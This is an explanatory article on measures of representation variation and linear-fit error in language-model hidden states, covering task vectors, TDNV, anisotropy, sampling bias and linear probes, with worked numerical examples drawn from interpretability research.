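# Representation variation and linear-fit error as measures of what a language model's hidden states encode

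## What are hidden states, contexts and tasks, and what are the two measures?

Before a language model produces its next word, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Measures of representation variation track how much these lists differ when the surrounding text changes, usually while the task that the text sets stays the same. Measures of linear-fit error track how much the best straight-line formula relating the lists to the task leaves unexplained. Researchers use both to find out whether the hidden states encode a rule, such as "translate to French", separately from the words that conveyed it.

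### Transformers and hidden states

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it starts by replacing each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum:

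vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention outputs + perceptron output

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, produces 560 hidden states for a prompt of 20 tokens, so every measurement has to specify a layer and a position. Most work on tasks uses the last position of the prompt, because the model computes its next-token prediction from the final layer's hidden state there.

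Information in these models flows only from left to right, so a hidden state depends on the token at its own position and the tokens before it. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) give the example "October was cold". The token at position 1 is "October" at every layer, but its vector changes between layers, and every other occurrence of "October" in a body of text has its own vector. They treat each such vector as the sum of an average part and a part that comes from the context. The two measures use much the same idea, usually with the task in place of the token.

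### Contexts and tasks

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers learned in training. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". The final item, here "Corn", is the query.

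*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts in the top and bottom rows below to show that the same query can require different answers. The middle row keeps the next-letter task but uses different examples.

| Prompt | Task | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| a → b, b → c, c → | next letter | d |
| p → q, f → g, c → | next letter | d |
| a → A, b → B, c → | to uppercase | C |

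The context is everything in the prompt before the position under study, including the examples, any instructions, the wording and the layout. The task is the rule or hidden variable that determines the right continuation. All three prompts have the same length and ending, so any difference between their hidden states at the final arrow comes from the examples.

Going from the top row to the bottom row changes both the task and the examples, because the examples convey the task. A single pair of prompts can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the examples. Researchers therefore run many prompts per task and compare averages. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 prompts per task, with 15 examples in each prompt by default.

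A task can be a list of numbers rather than a label like "next letter". In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on several artificial problems, including linear regression. In the regression problem, each task is a list of six weights. A prompt presents pairs of an input (six numbers) and an output (the weighted sum of those numbers, plus some noise), and the model has to predict the output for the next input. The pairs are the context, and the weights never appear in the prompt.

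### The two questions

Representation variation measures how far the hidden-state vector moves when the context changes but the task stays the same. Linear-fit error measures how well a linear formula can relate the vector and the task.

To answer the movement question, researchers compare the top and middle rows of the table, over many such pairs. If the hidden state at the arrow hardly moves, what it encodes at that layer depends little on which letters served as examples. It might still encode nothing about the task, because a vector that is the same for every prompt would not move either. Some measures therefore also account for how far apart the hidden states for different tasks are.

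The straight-line question is whether a linear formula can predict the task from the hidden state, or the hidden state from the task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on Google's open Gemma 3 models. They trained linear decoders to identify, from a single hidden state, which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. Such a decoder may succeed even when hidden states vary a lot between prompts, provided they don't vary along the directions the decoder uses.

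### Averages and spread

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose four prompts, two for task A and two for task B, produce the hidden states below. The first coordinate reflects the task, and the second reflects the prompt's wording.

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
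| Task B | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| Average | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The mean of a set of vectors is the average taken one coordinate at a time. For task A, the first coordinates average to 3 and the second coordinates, 1 and −1, average to 0. Averaging over wordings removes the wording and leaves the task, while averaging down a column removes the task and leaves the wording.

The variance of a set of vectors is the average squared distance from the vectors to their mean, where squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. When the vectors fall into groups, the law of total variance splits this spread exactly:

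total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Each group counts in proportion to its size. The step from the overall mean to any vector is the step to its group's mean plus the step from there to the vector. Squaring the combined step gives the two squared lengths and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations from a group's mean sum to zero, so only the two squared lengths contribute to the average.

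When the groups are tasks, the between-group part is the spread that the task accounts for, and the within-group part is the rest. The law holds for any grouping, but the size of each part depends on the groups chosen. Yan and colleagues group hidden states by both task and current token. Splitting groups further can never raise the within-group part, so on the same data their grouping leaves at most as much unexplained spread as grouping by task alone. A small within-group part under their grouping does not show that the task accounts for most of the spread, because the current token may account for it instead.

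### Straight-line fits and R²

A linear map turns one list of numbers into another. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a fixed weight and adding the results. Researchers nearly always allow an added constant, which makes the map affine, but the literature mostly calls both kinds linear. If the task is a label, it needs a numerical code before a map can relate to it, so tasks A and B could become +1 and −1. Regression weights are already numbers, so they don't need a code.

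The usual score for such a map is R², the coefficient of determination. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, give it in this form:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the fit ÷ variance of the target)

The target is whatever the map has to predict. R² equals 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit that does no better than always predicting the target's average. It can fall below 0, for instance when a map fitted to one set of prompts predicts another set worse than the average would. Dividing the squared error by the target's variance matters because, as Chicco and colleagues point out, a mean squared error of 0.7 can belong to an excellent fit or a poor one, depending on how widely the target varies. Linear-fit error often means 1 − R², the share of the target's variance that the map fails to explain.

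The fit can predict the task from the hidden state (a decoding fit, which many papers call a linear probe) or the hidden state from the task (a reverse fit). The two fits have different targets, so the variance in the R² formula differs and their R² values are not interchangeable.

### Task vectors

If a task's hidden states cluster around an average, that average is a natural candidate for the model's encoding of the task. From here on, a task vector is a task's mean hidden state minus the overall mean. In the example the overall mean is (0, 0), so the task vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each of the four hidden states is the sum of the overall mean, a task vector and a wording part. For example, (3, −1) = (0, 0) + (3, 0) + (0, −1). The task vector is the context-independent structure here, because it depends on the task and stays the same when the rest of the context changes. Yan and colleagues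 define a task vector as the limit of this centred mean as the context grows long. They test whether real hidden states split into the same kind of sum, with a part for the current token in place of the wording part.

The idea comes from two papers of October 2023. Hendel and colleagues proposed that in-context learning has two stages: early layers compress the examples into a single vector, and later layers apply that vector to the query. To separate the stages, they ran the model on a prompt with examples and a dummy query, such as "Plum", and copied the hidden state at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on the real query without examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. Over 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the copied state, the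 models reached only 10–20%. Another of their results informally answers the question about movement. When they produced 50 such vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query each time, vectors of the same task lay closer together than vectors of different tasks.

Todd and colleagues averaged the hidden state at the last token over many prompts for one task, then added that mean to the hidden state of a new prompt with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, adding the mean for antonyms made the model produce the opposite of an unseen word 24.3% of the time. They then identified a few attention heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when transplanted into prompts with scrambled answers. They summed those heads' average outputs and called the result a function vector. Across six tasks, GPT-J correctly answered 5.5% of queries that had no examples, 9.5%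 when the mean hidden state was added and 57.5% when the function vector was added. The mean hidden state therefore carries task information that the model can use, but the function vector steers the model better.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also distinguishes function vectors, which come from selected attention heads, from task vectors, which come from the hidden states themselves. Prompt wording also affects function vectors. Todd and colleagues added their function vectors to bare queries in 20 other prompt layouts and raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), function vectors are nonetheless specific to a style of prompting, while another set of attention heads encodes the task in a form that different styles share. Both findings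 can hold, because a vector from one style may work in another even if prompts in that other style would have produced a different vector. The second coordinate of the example roughly represents this situation.

Other papers define task vectors differently. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term from earlier work on directions in a model's weights, which is a different subject. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if inserting it brings accuracy close to that of a prompt with examples and above that of a prompt without any. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) subtract the hidden state of the bare query from that of the same query with instructions or examples, and average the difference over 256 queries.

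This last change can alter the angle between task vectors. If bare queries in the four-point example had an average hidden state of (0, −2), the task vectors would become (3, 2) and (−3, 2). They would be as far apart as before but would no longer point in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues say that competing definitions of a task vector have sometimes led to contradictory results.

### Why the formulas matter more than the names

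Neither of the two measures has a standard name, and the existing names can mislead. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses "self-similarity" for how closely a word's hidden states point in the same direction across different sentences. Self-similarity equals 1 when context has no effect. The "within-task variance" of Jiang and colleagues equals 0 in that case, and it is computed with the task held fixed rather than the word. The "mean-field deviation" of Adler and colleagues measures how far a single attention head's output departs from what average attention would predict. All three measures relate to dependence on context, but none can be converted into another.

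Linear-fit errors have the same problem, though it is harder to see, because two error scores can both run from 0 upwards and still divide by different quantities. The normalised "probe error" in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) divides the mean squared error by the target's average squared size, while 1 − R² divides it by the target's variance. The two scores are equal when the target averages zero. If the target is instead a single number with average 10 and variance 1, a useless fit that ignores the hidden states and always predicts 10 has a 1 − R² of 1 but a normalised probe error of 1/101, or about 0.01.

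## How is variation across contexts computed?

All measures of representation variation start with many hidden states per task, each from a different prompt. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the tasks.
2. Sample many prompts for each task, changing the context and leaving the task alone.
3. Choose a layer and a token position.
4. Run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state at that layer and position.
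5. Average the saved vectors, once for each task and once over all tasks.
6. Measure how far the individual vectors lie from these averages.

Jiang and colleagues followed these steps for two groups of five tasks. One group contains letter tasks like those in the earlier table. In the other, the answer is a property of a list, such as its first element or its length. The researchers saved the hidden state at the final arrow in every layer.

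The sampling in step 2 determines which changes of context the result covers. Every prompt for the letter tasks had the same query, so only the examples contributed to the spread. Hendel and colleagues also varied the query, so the spread among their vectors includes any effect of the query. A small spread in the letter tasks is no evidence that the hidden state would stay similar if the query changed.

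A hidden state also depends partly on its token's position in the text. In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) used seven language models to compare vectors for the same word in the same sense across different sentences. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the most similar vectors belonged to words that open a sentence, such as "Microscopically" and "Petitioner". If the position varies between prompts, part of the spread comes from position rather than from examples or wording. Prompts with the same layout and number of examples mostly avoid this. In one of their analyses, Yan and colleagues subtract the average hidden state at each position.

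The position also has to come late enough for the model to have identified the task. Yan and colleagues estimate task vectors in their small transformers by averaging over a window of roughly 15 to 30 positions near the end of the sequence, with 1,024 sequences per task. In their regression problem, they save hidden states only at the inputs, where the model makes its predictions.

### Spread within tasks and distance between them

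Within-task variance is the simplest of the measures:

within-task variance of task t = average of ‖h − m(t)‖² over the prompts for t

Here h is a hidden state, m(t) is the mean hidden state of task t, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. In the four-point example from the previous section, task A's vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and task B's are (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both of task A's vectors are at a squared distance of 1 from their mean, (3, 0), so task A's within-task variance is 1. Task B's is also 1.

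Total variance uses the overall mean, (0, 0), instead of the task means. Every point's squared distance from the overall mean is 3² + 1² = 10, so the total variance is 10. The spread of the task means accounts for 9 of that 10.

The residual variance ratio compares the two:

residual variance ratio = variance within groups ÷ total variance

With tasks as the groups, the ratio is 1/10, or 0.1. Yan and colleagues instead group by combination of task and current token, and give every combination equal weight. The within-group and between-group parts then add up exactly to the total only if the combinations are equally common.

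Jiang and colleagues divide by the distance between tasks instead of the total variance. They adapted their task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) from a measure of how tightly an image classifier groups its classes. For two tasks t and u:

TDNV of the pair = (variance within t + variance within u) ÷ (2 × ‖m(t) − m(u)‖²)

The full TDNV sums the values for all ordered pairs of tasks. In the example, the task means are 6 apart, so the pair's value is (1 + 1) ÷ (2 × 36) = 1/36. The sum counts A with B and B with A separately, so the full TDNV is 1/18. In pretrained models, TDNV falls and then rises with depth.

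TDNV is a sum over ordered pairs of tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks. Two tasks make two ordered pairs, and five make twenty. TDNV values from studies with different numbers of tasks are therefore comparable only after dividing each by its number of pairs.

A single pair of similar tasks can also dominate the sum. Suppose a third task has its mean at (3, 0.5), very close to task A, and a within-task variance of 1. TDNV jumps from 0.06 to 8.1 because it divides pair by pair. The residual variance ratio rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 because it averages over all tasks before dividing, and most of the total spread still comes from task B being far away. A high TDNV may therefore mean that all tasks overlap or that only two do, so the individual pairs are worth checking.

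### Adding a second factor

In the example, the wording of the prompt accounts for everything that the task leaves over. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can show this by treating wording as a second factor. It writes the mean hidden state for each combination of task and wording as a sum:

combination mean = overall mean + task effect + wording effect + interaction

The task effects are the task vectors, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the wording effects, computed the same way, are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The interaction is what remains of each hidden state after subtracting the other parts, which is 0 for every hidden state in the example. Of the total variance of 10, task accounts for 9 and wording for 1. When the groups are combinations of task and wording, the residual variance ratio is also 0.

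That residual would be 0 for any four vectors, because each combination contains only one vector, which equals its own mean. A real study needs several prompts per combination for the residual to be informative.

The interaction of 0 does carry information. It means that a change of wording moves the hidden state in the same way whichever task the prompt sets. To see the alternative, swap task B's two points, so that the first wording gives (−3, −1) and the second gives (−3, 1). The first wording now moves the hidden state up for task A and down for task B. Averaged over tasks, each wording has no effect at all, and the variance of 1 that belonged to wording becomes interaction. Yan and colleagues report this part as a share:

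interaction share = interaction ÷ (task part + token part + interaction)

Their second factor is the current token instead of the wording. In the swapped example, the share is 1 ÷ (9 + 0 + 1) = 0.1. The swap leaves the within-task variance, the total variance and TDNV unchanged, so none of them can detect an interaction.

When the interaction is large, adding a fixed task vector to a fixed wording vector cannot reproduce the hidden states. The task still has a mean, but the model encodes some information about the task differently in each context. In trained toy models, the interaction's share ranges from under 0.001 to about 0.5, depending on the problem and the layer.

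Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply the same split to words and grammatical classes. The hidden state for "walk" as a verb has a part common to all uses of "walk", a part common to all verbs and an interaction specific to "walk" as a verb. They also trained small networks on artificial languages with or without such an interaction. Some networks included a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. The widest of these still developed a small interaction when trained on languages without one, with a median share of 0.0056. A test that should give a false positive in about 5% of runs detected this interaction in 45%. Networks without the nonlinear step can't produce an interaction from such data. A small interaction may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than the language.

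When the second factor varies continuously, there are no combinations to average over, as in the regression problem of Yan and colleagues, where the current token is a list of six numbers. They fit two linear formulas to the hidden states. In the simpler one, the current input has the same effect in every task, and in the fuller one, each task has its own set of slopes. The interaction share is the gain in R² from the simpler to the fuller formula, divided by the R² of the fuller one. The residual is what the fuller formula leaves unexplained. It includes any nonlinear dependence on the current input, so it can overstate how much of the hidden state is unrelated to the task and the input.

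### Earlier measures for single words

Before researchers measured variation within tasks, they measured it within words. Ethayarajh took sentences from a set of text-similarity benchmarks and studied words that occurred in at least five contexts. The models were ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019. Two of the three measures use cosine similarity:

cosine of u and v = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

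The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unlike variance, it does not depend on length, so a hidden state that only doubled in length between contexts would count as unchanged.

- Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's hidden states in different contexts. For the two vectors of task A, the same formula gives 0.8.
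- Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between the hidden states of the words in a sentence and the mean of those hidden states. It helps to show what context does to a word. If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the context pulls all the words of a sentence towards one another.
- Maximum explainable variance is the share of the summed squared length of a word's vectors that lies along the best single direction. It sets an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them all. For task A it is 0.9, because the first coordinate holds 18 of the 20 units of squared length.

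Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was among the lowest for words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but appear in many kinds of sentences. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation more than the number of its meanings. Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo and fell in BERT, while in GPT-2 words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words. On average, a single direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. These results include a correction for a property of the hidden states that inflates all three measures.

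### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The hidden states are anisotropic, meaning they occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and almost 1 in its last layer.

Adding (0, 100) to all four points of the example has the same effect. Task A's points move to (3, 101) and (3, 99), and task B's to (−3, 101) and (−3, 99). All four now lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine between tasks rises from −0.9 to about 0.998, and the cosine within task A rises from 0.8 to almost exactly 1. The distances between the points do not change, so every variance, and therefore TDNV, stays the same.

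Ethayarajh's correction subtracts a baseline for random words from each measure. For self-similarity, the baseline is the average cosine between random words. Subtraction shifts the values without rescaling them, so it can't restore the gap in the example between the cosine within task A and the average cosine between tasks, which shrinks from 1.7 to about 0.002. Wang and Zhang obtained similarly compressed values from real models. In BERT's last layer, uses of the same word in the same sense had an average cosine of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for random words. GPT-2's values were 0.99 and 0.97.

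The gap of 0.02 alone does not show that GPT-2 encodes word senses more weakly than BERT. However, Wang and Zhang also trained a small network to judge whether two hidden states represented the same word sense, and it was right 86% of the time with BERT but only 60% with GPT-2. Either GPT-2's last layer holds less information about sense, or its extreme vectors make such a network harder to train.

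Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to a few coordinates, which they named rogue dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed about 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate contributed 99% or more.

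Rogue dimensions also affect which tokens count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one such dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained only about 5% of the variance in the original ones. But setting rogue dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The values of these dimensions depend heavily on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text.

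Shifting all the points equally does not change their variance, but a coordinate with a very wide spread can still dominate it. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for ordinary distance, which within-task variance and TDNV are both based on. Suppose the four points have a third coordinate, equal to 30 for the first wording of each task and −30 for the second. The within-task variance rises from 1 to 901 and the residual variance ratio from 0.1 to 0.99, although the distance between the tasks is unchanged. The ratio would be the same whether or not the model used the third coordinate.

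The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it does not reduce the wide spread. Full standardization brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. Houghton and colleagues divide by the standard deviation for the same reason.

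The drawback of standardizing is that it treats every coordinate as equally important. In the original example without the third coordinate, standardizing turns the points into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The residual variance ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because the wide spread between tasks now counts the same as the narrow spread between wordings. Ratios from standardized and raw hidden states are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and prompts.

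### Why raw variance is not comparable across layers

A layer can have a larger variance than the one before it simply because its vectors are longer. Doubling every vector multiplies all variances by four, although the arrangement of the points is the same. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, start from an identity that connects length and spread:

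mean squared length = squared length of the mean + variance

It holds for any set of vectors. Task A's two vectors each have a squared length of 10, which is the sum of the mean vector's squared length, 9, and the variance, 1.

The authors applied the identity to about 12 million hidden states from BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and GPT-2, grouped by token. Within a middle layer of BERT or RoBERTa, the mean squared length is nearly the same for every token, so a token whose mean lies far from the origin must have a small variance. For example, "once" and "winked" compare as follows in layer 6 of BERT.

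| Token | Mean squared length | Squared length of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
| winked | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |

The trade-off is almost perfect in the middle layer of the larger RoBERTa model, where a straight line with a slope of −1.008 fits the tokens with an R² of 0.999. It is much weaker in GPT-2, where the steepest slope is about −0.2 and R² peaks at around 0.5. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira attribute the difference to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size. BERT and RoBERTa apply it to the output of each layer, which keeps the lengths of the hidden states nearly constant, while GPT-2 applies it earlier within the layer, so the lengths can grow.

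The trade-off applies to different tokens within one layer. Across layers, the mean squared length changes, and raw variance changes with it. In GPT-2, total variance rises with depth but makes up a shrinking share of the mean squared length. Raw variance alone would therefore show the hidden states spreading out in later layers, even though they draw closer together relative to their length.

Dividing by the mean squared length removes the effect of scale, but it makes the result depend on where the origin is. The residual variance ratio and TDNV depend on neither scale nor the position of the origin. The table gives the values for the four points after each change discussed so far.

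| | Original | (0, 100) added | Doubled | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between tasks | −0.9 | 0.998 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Within-task variance | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total variance | 10 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Total variance ÷ mean squared length | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual variance ratio (task only) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TDNV | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

For comparisons between layers, then, the last two rows are the safer choice, provided that no rogue dimension dominates some layers and not others.

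### Sampling error

Researchers estimate a task's mean by averaging over a sample of prompts, and the error in that estimate biases the measures. With N prompts per task, the within-task variance formula gives on average (N − 1)/N of the true value, because the sampled points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The squared distance between two task means is overestimated on average by the sum of the two within-task variances divided by N. Both errors lower TDNV, so tasks look better separated than they are.

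The effect can be large when N is small. If a model represented two tasks identically, the true distance between them would be 0 and TDNV would be infinite. With 100 prompts per task whose representations vary in many directions, the formula would instead give about 50 per ordered pair. With two prompts per task, it would give about 0.5, which could be mistaken for a real difference between the tasks.

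Interactions are especially vulnerable, because they are what remains after the other effects and so collect the noise. Houghton and colleagues remove the bias by splitting the data. They divide the occurrences of each word in each class into two halves and estimate every component separately in each half. If the true interaction is g and the two estimates are g + e₁ and g + e₂, they multiply the estimates coordinate by coordinate and add up the products:

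(g + e₁) · (g + e₂) = ‖g‖² + g · e₁ + g · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ come from different occurrences, so they are independent, and each averages to zero. The last three terms therefore vanish on average, leaving the true squared length. Squaring a single estimate would give ‖g‖² + ‖e‖² on average, which is too large. The method would fail if the same material appeared in both halves, because the errors would no longer be independent. To judge whether a component is real, the researchers repeat the random split 200 times and check whether the resulting interval excludes zero.

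They tested the method in 252,000 simulated runs, using artificial vectors whose components they had set. With 24 occurrences per word and class and at least 768 coordinates, a true interaction share of 0.100 gave a median estimate of 0.101. When the true share was 0, the median estimate was 0.000, and the check gave a false positive in about 5% of runs. Raising the variance across contexts to 50 times the variance between words and classes left the estimates almost unchanged.

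Individual estimates still vary between runs. With only ten occurrences per word and class and no true interaction, one run in twenty gave an interaction share above 0.064. The false-positive rate was also higher for very short vectors, reaching 14% for the class effect with eight coordinates.

The correction matters for real hidden states because so much of their variation counts as noise here. In six pretrained models, Houghton and colleagues found that 56% to 72% of the variation in a word's hidden states was specific to the individual context. The interaction made up 2% to 8% of the total variation, but 4.5% to 24.5% of the word, class and interaction parts combined.

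## How is linear-fit error computed?

A linear-fit error requires the same saved hidden states as the measures of variation, plus the value of the task variable for each prompt.

### Least squares, ridge and logistic regression

The standard method is ordinary least squares. For a task variable y that is a single number, a decoding fit picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

mean squared error = average of (y − w·h − b)² over the prompts

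Here w·h is the weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. If the task variable is a list of numbers, the method fits each number separately. Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of y gives 1 − R².

The best weights have an exact formula. After subtracting the averages, stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix H and the values of y in a column. Then:

w = (HᵀH)⁻¹ Hᵀy

HᵀH measures how the coordinates vary together, and Hᵀy measures how each coordinate varies with the task variable. In the four-point example, task A has the hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1), and task B has (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). With the labels +1 for A and −1 for B, HᵀH has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Hᵀy is (12, 0). The weights are 12/36 = 1/3 and 0/4 = 0. The map therefore divides the first coordinate by 3 and ignores the second. It reproduces all four labels, so 1 − R² is 0.

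Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖², where λ is a number that the researcher chooses:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 4, the first weight in the example shrinks from 12/36 to 12/40, the predictions become ±0.9 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.01. The penalty increases the error more when the information lies in a direction with little spread. Decoding the wording instead of the task uses the second coordinate, where the same λ halves the weight and gives an error of 0.25. Rescaling the coordinates therefore changes a ridge fit, but doesn't change the decoding R² from ordinary least squares.

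For tasks that are labels, many researchers use logistic regression, which turns w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the hidden state at a sentence's last token:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

loss = −(average log of the probability assigned to the correct label) + α‖w‖²

The researchers tuned α, which is equivalent to λ, on a separate development set. Without a penalty, the four points have no best solution because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. For example, weights of (1, 0) give a loss of 0.049, and weights of (2, 0) give 0.0025.

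The usual scores for a classifier are accuracy and AUROC (also called AUC). AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. High values of these scores are easier to reach than a high R². For example, if a single coordinate takes the values 5 and 1 for task A and −1 and −5 for task B, a classifier can separate the tasks perfectly, but the least-squares fit to the labels has an R² of only 0.69.

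### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a decoding fit to test an exact prediction about what hidden states encode, and later studies have adopted the approach. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources. Each source moves between internal states that never appear in the sequence. The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, the probability of each internal state given the tokens so far.

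One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). Before any digit appears, each point in the cycle has probability 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The belief state is then 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 does. If the second digit is also 1, it must be a random digit that followed the fixed 1, so the next digit must be 0.

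For their main experiment, the researchers chose a source with three internal states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They ran the model on all possible input sequences, saved the 64-coordinate hidden states at every position, and used least squares to fit a linear map from the hidden states to the belief states. The mean squared error in the final layer was about 0.0004, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle because it could only predict the average.

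A second source emits two random digits and then a digit that indicates whether they differ. Some of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. No single layer gave a good fit, but joining the hidden states of all layers into one vector did. Distances between the fitted points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The hidden states therefore encode more than is needed to predict the next token. Joining layers can never raise the error on the data used for the fit, because the map can give the extra coordinates a weight of zero. A lower error after joining is informative only if it also appears on new data or if fitting shuffled targets gives a higher error.

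### Decoding and reverse fits

A reverse fit predicts the hidden state from the label. In the four-point example, the best prediction is label × (3, 0), which is the task mean. The fit leaves the within-task variance unexplained. This variance is 1 of the 10 units of total variance, so R² is 0.9, although the decoding fit was perfect.

Variation in the hidden state due to wording counts as error in the reverse fit but need not affect the decoding fit. For example, adding the coordinate from the previous section that equals 30 for one wording and −30 for the other leaves the decoding R² at 1 but lowers the reverse R² to 0.01. A high decoding R² therefore shows that the task can be decoded linearly from the hidden state, while a high reverse R² shows that little else varies there.

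A reverse fit, which predicts hidden states from the task, connects the two families of measures when it has one input for each task label. Its best prediction is then the mean hidden state for each task, so its 1 − R² equals the residual variance ratio with tasks as groups, which is 0.1 here. If the task is instead a list of numbers, such as regression weights, the task means may not depend linearly on those numbers, and the error can be larger than the ratio. Yan and colleagues also fit hidden states from the task, but as mixtures of task vectors.

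The weights of a decoding fit can also point in a very different direction from the task vector. Suppose a change of wording moves the hidden state by (4, 1) or (−4, −1) instead of (0, 1) or (0, −1). The hidden states become (7, 1) and (−1, −1) for task A, and (1, 1) and (−7, −1) for task B. The task vectors are still (3, 0) and (−3, 0), but the first coordinate alone no longer gives the label. The decoding fit has to cancel the effect of the wording, so its weights are 1/3 and −4/3, which form an angle of 76° with the task vector.

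Such differences matter for experiments that edit hidden states. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two sources that influence each other and fitted the belief state about each source in both directions. The directions from the decoding and reverse fits had an average overlap of only 0.05, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. To change the belief about one source, they edited the final layer's hidden state by adding a vector from the reverse fit, which moved the model's prediction about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for the new belief. They describe the reverse fit as crucial because decoding fits sometimes picked up low-variance directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output. The edits were less reliable with another type of source, and in one case the prediction moved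 away from its target.

### Overfitting

To fit 1,000 prompts perfectly, a linear map on hidden states with 4,096 coordinates must satisfy 1,000 equations, one per prompt. It has 4,097 adjustable values, one weight per coordinate plus a constant. Unless some hidden states are exact combinations of others, a perfect solution exists for any labels, including random ones. An R² of 1 on those prompts is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the task.

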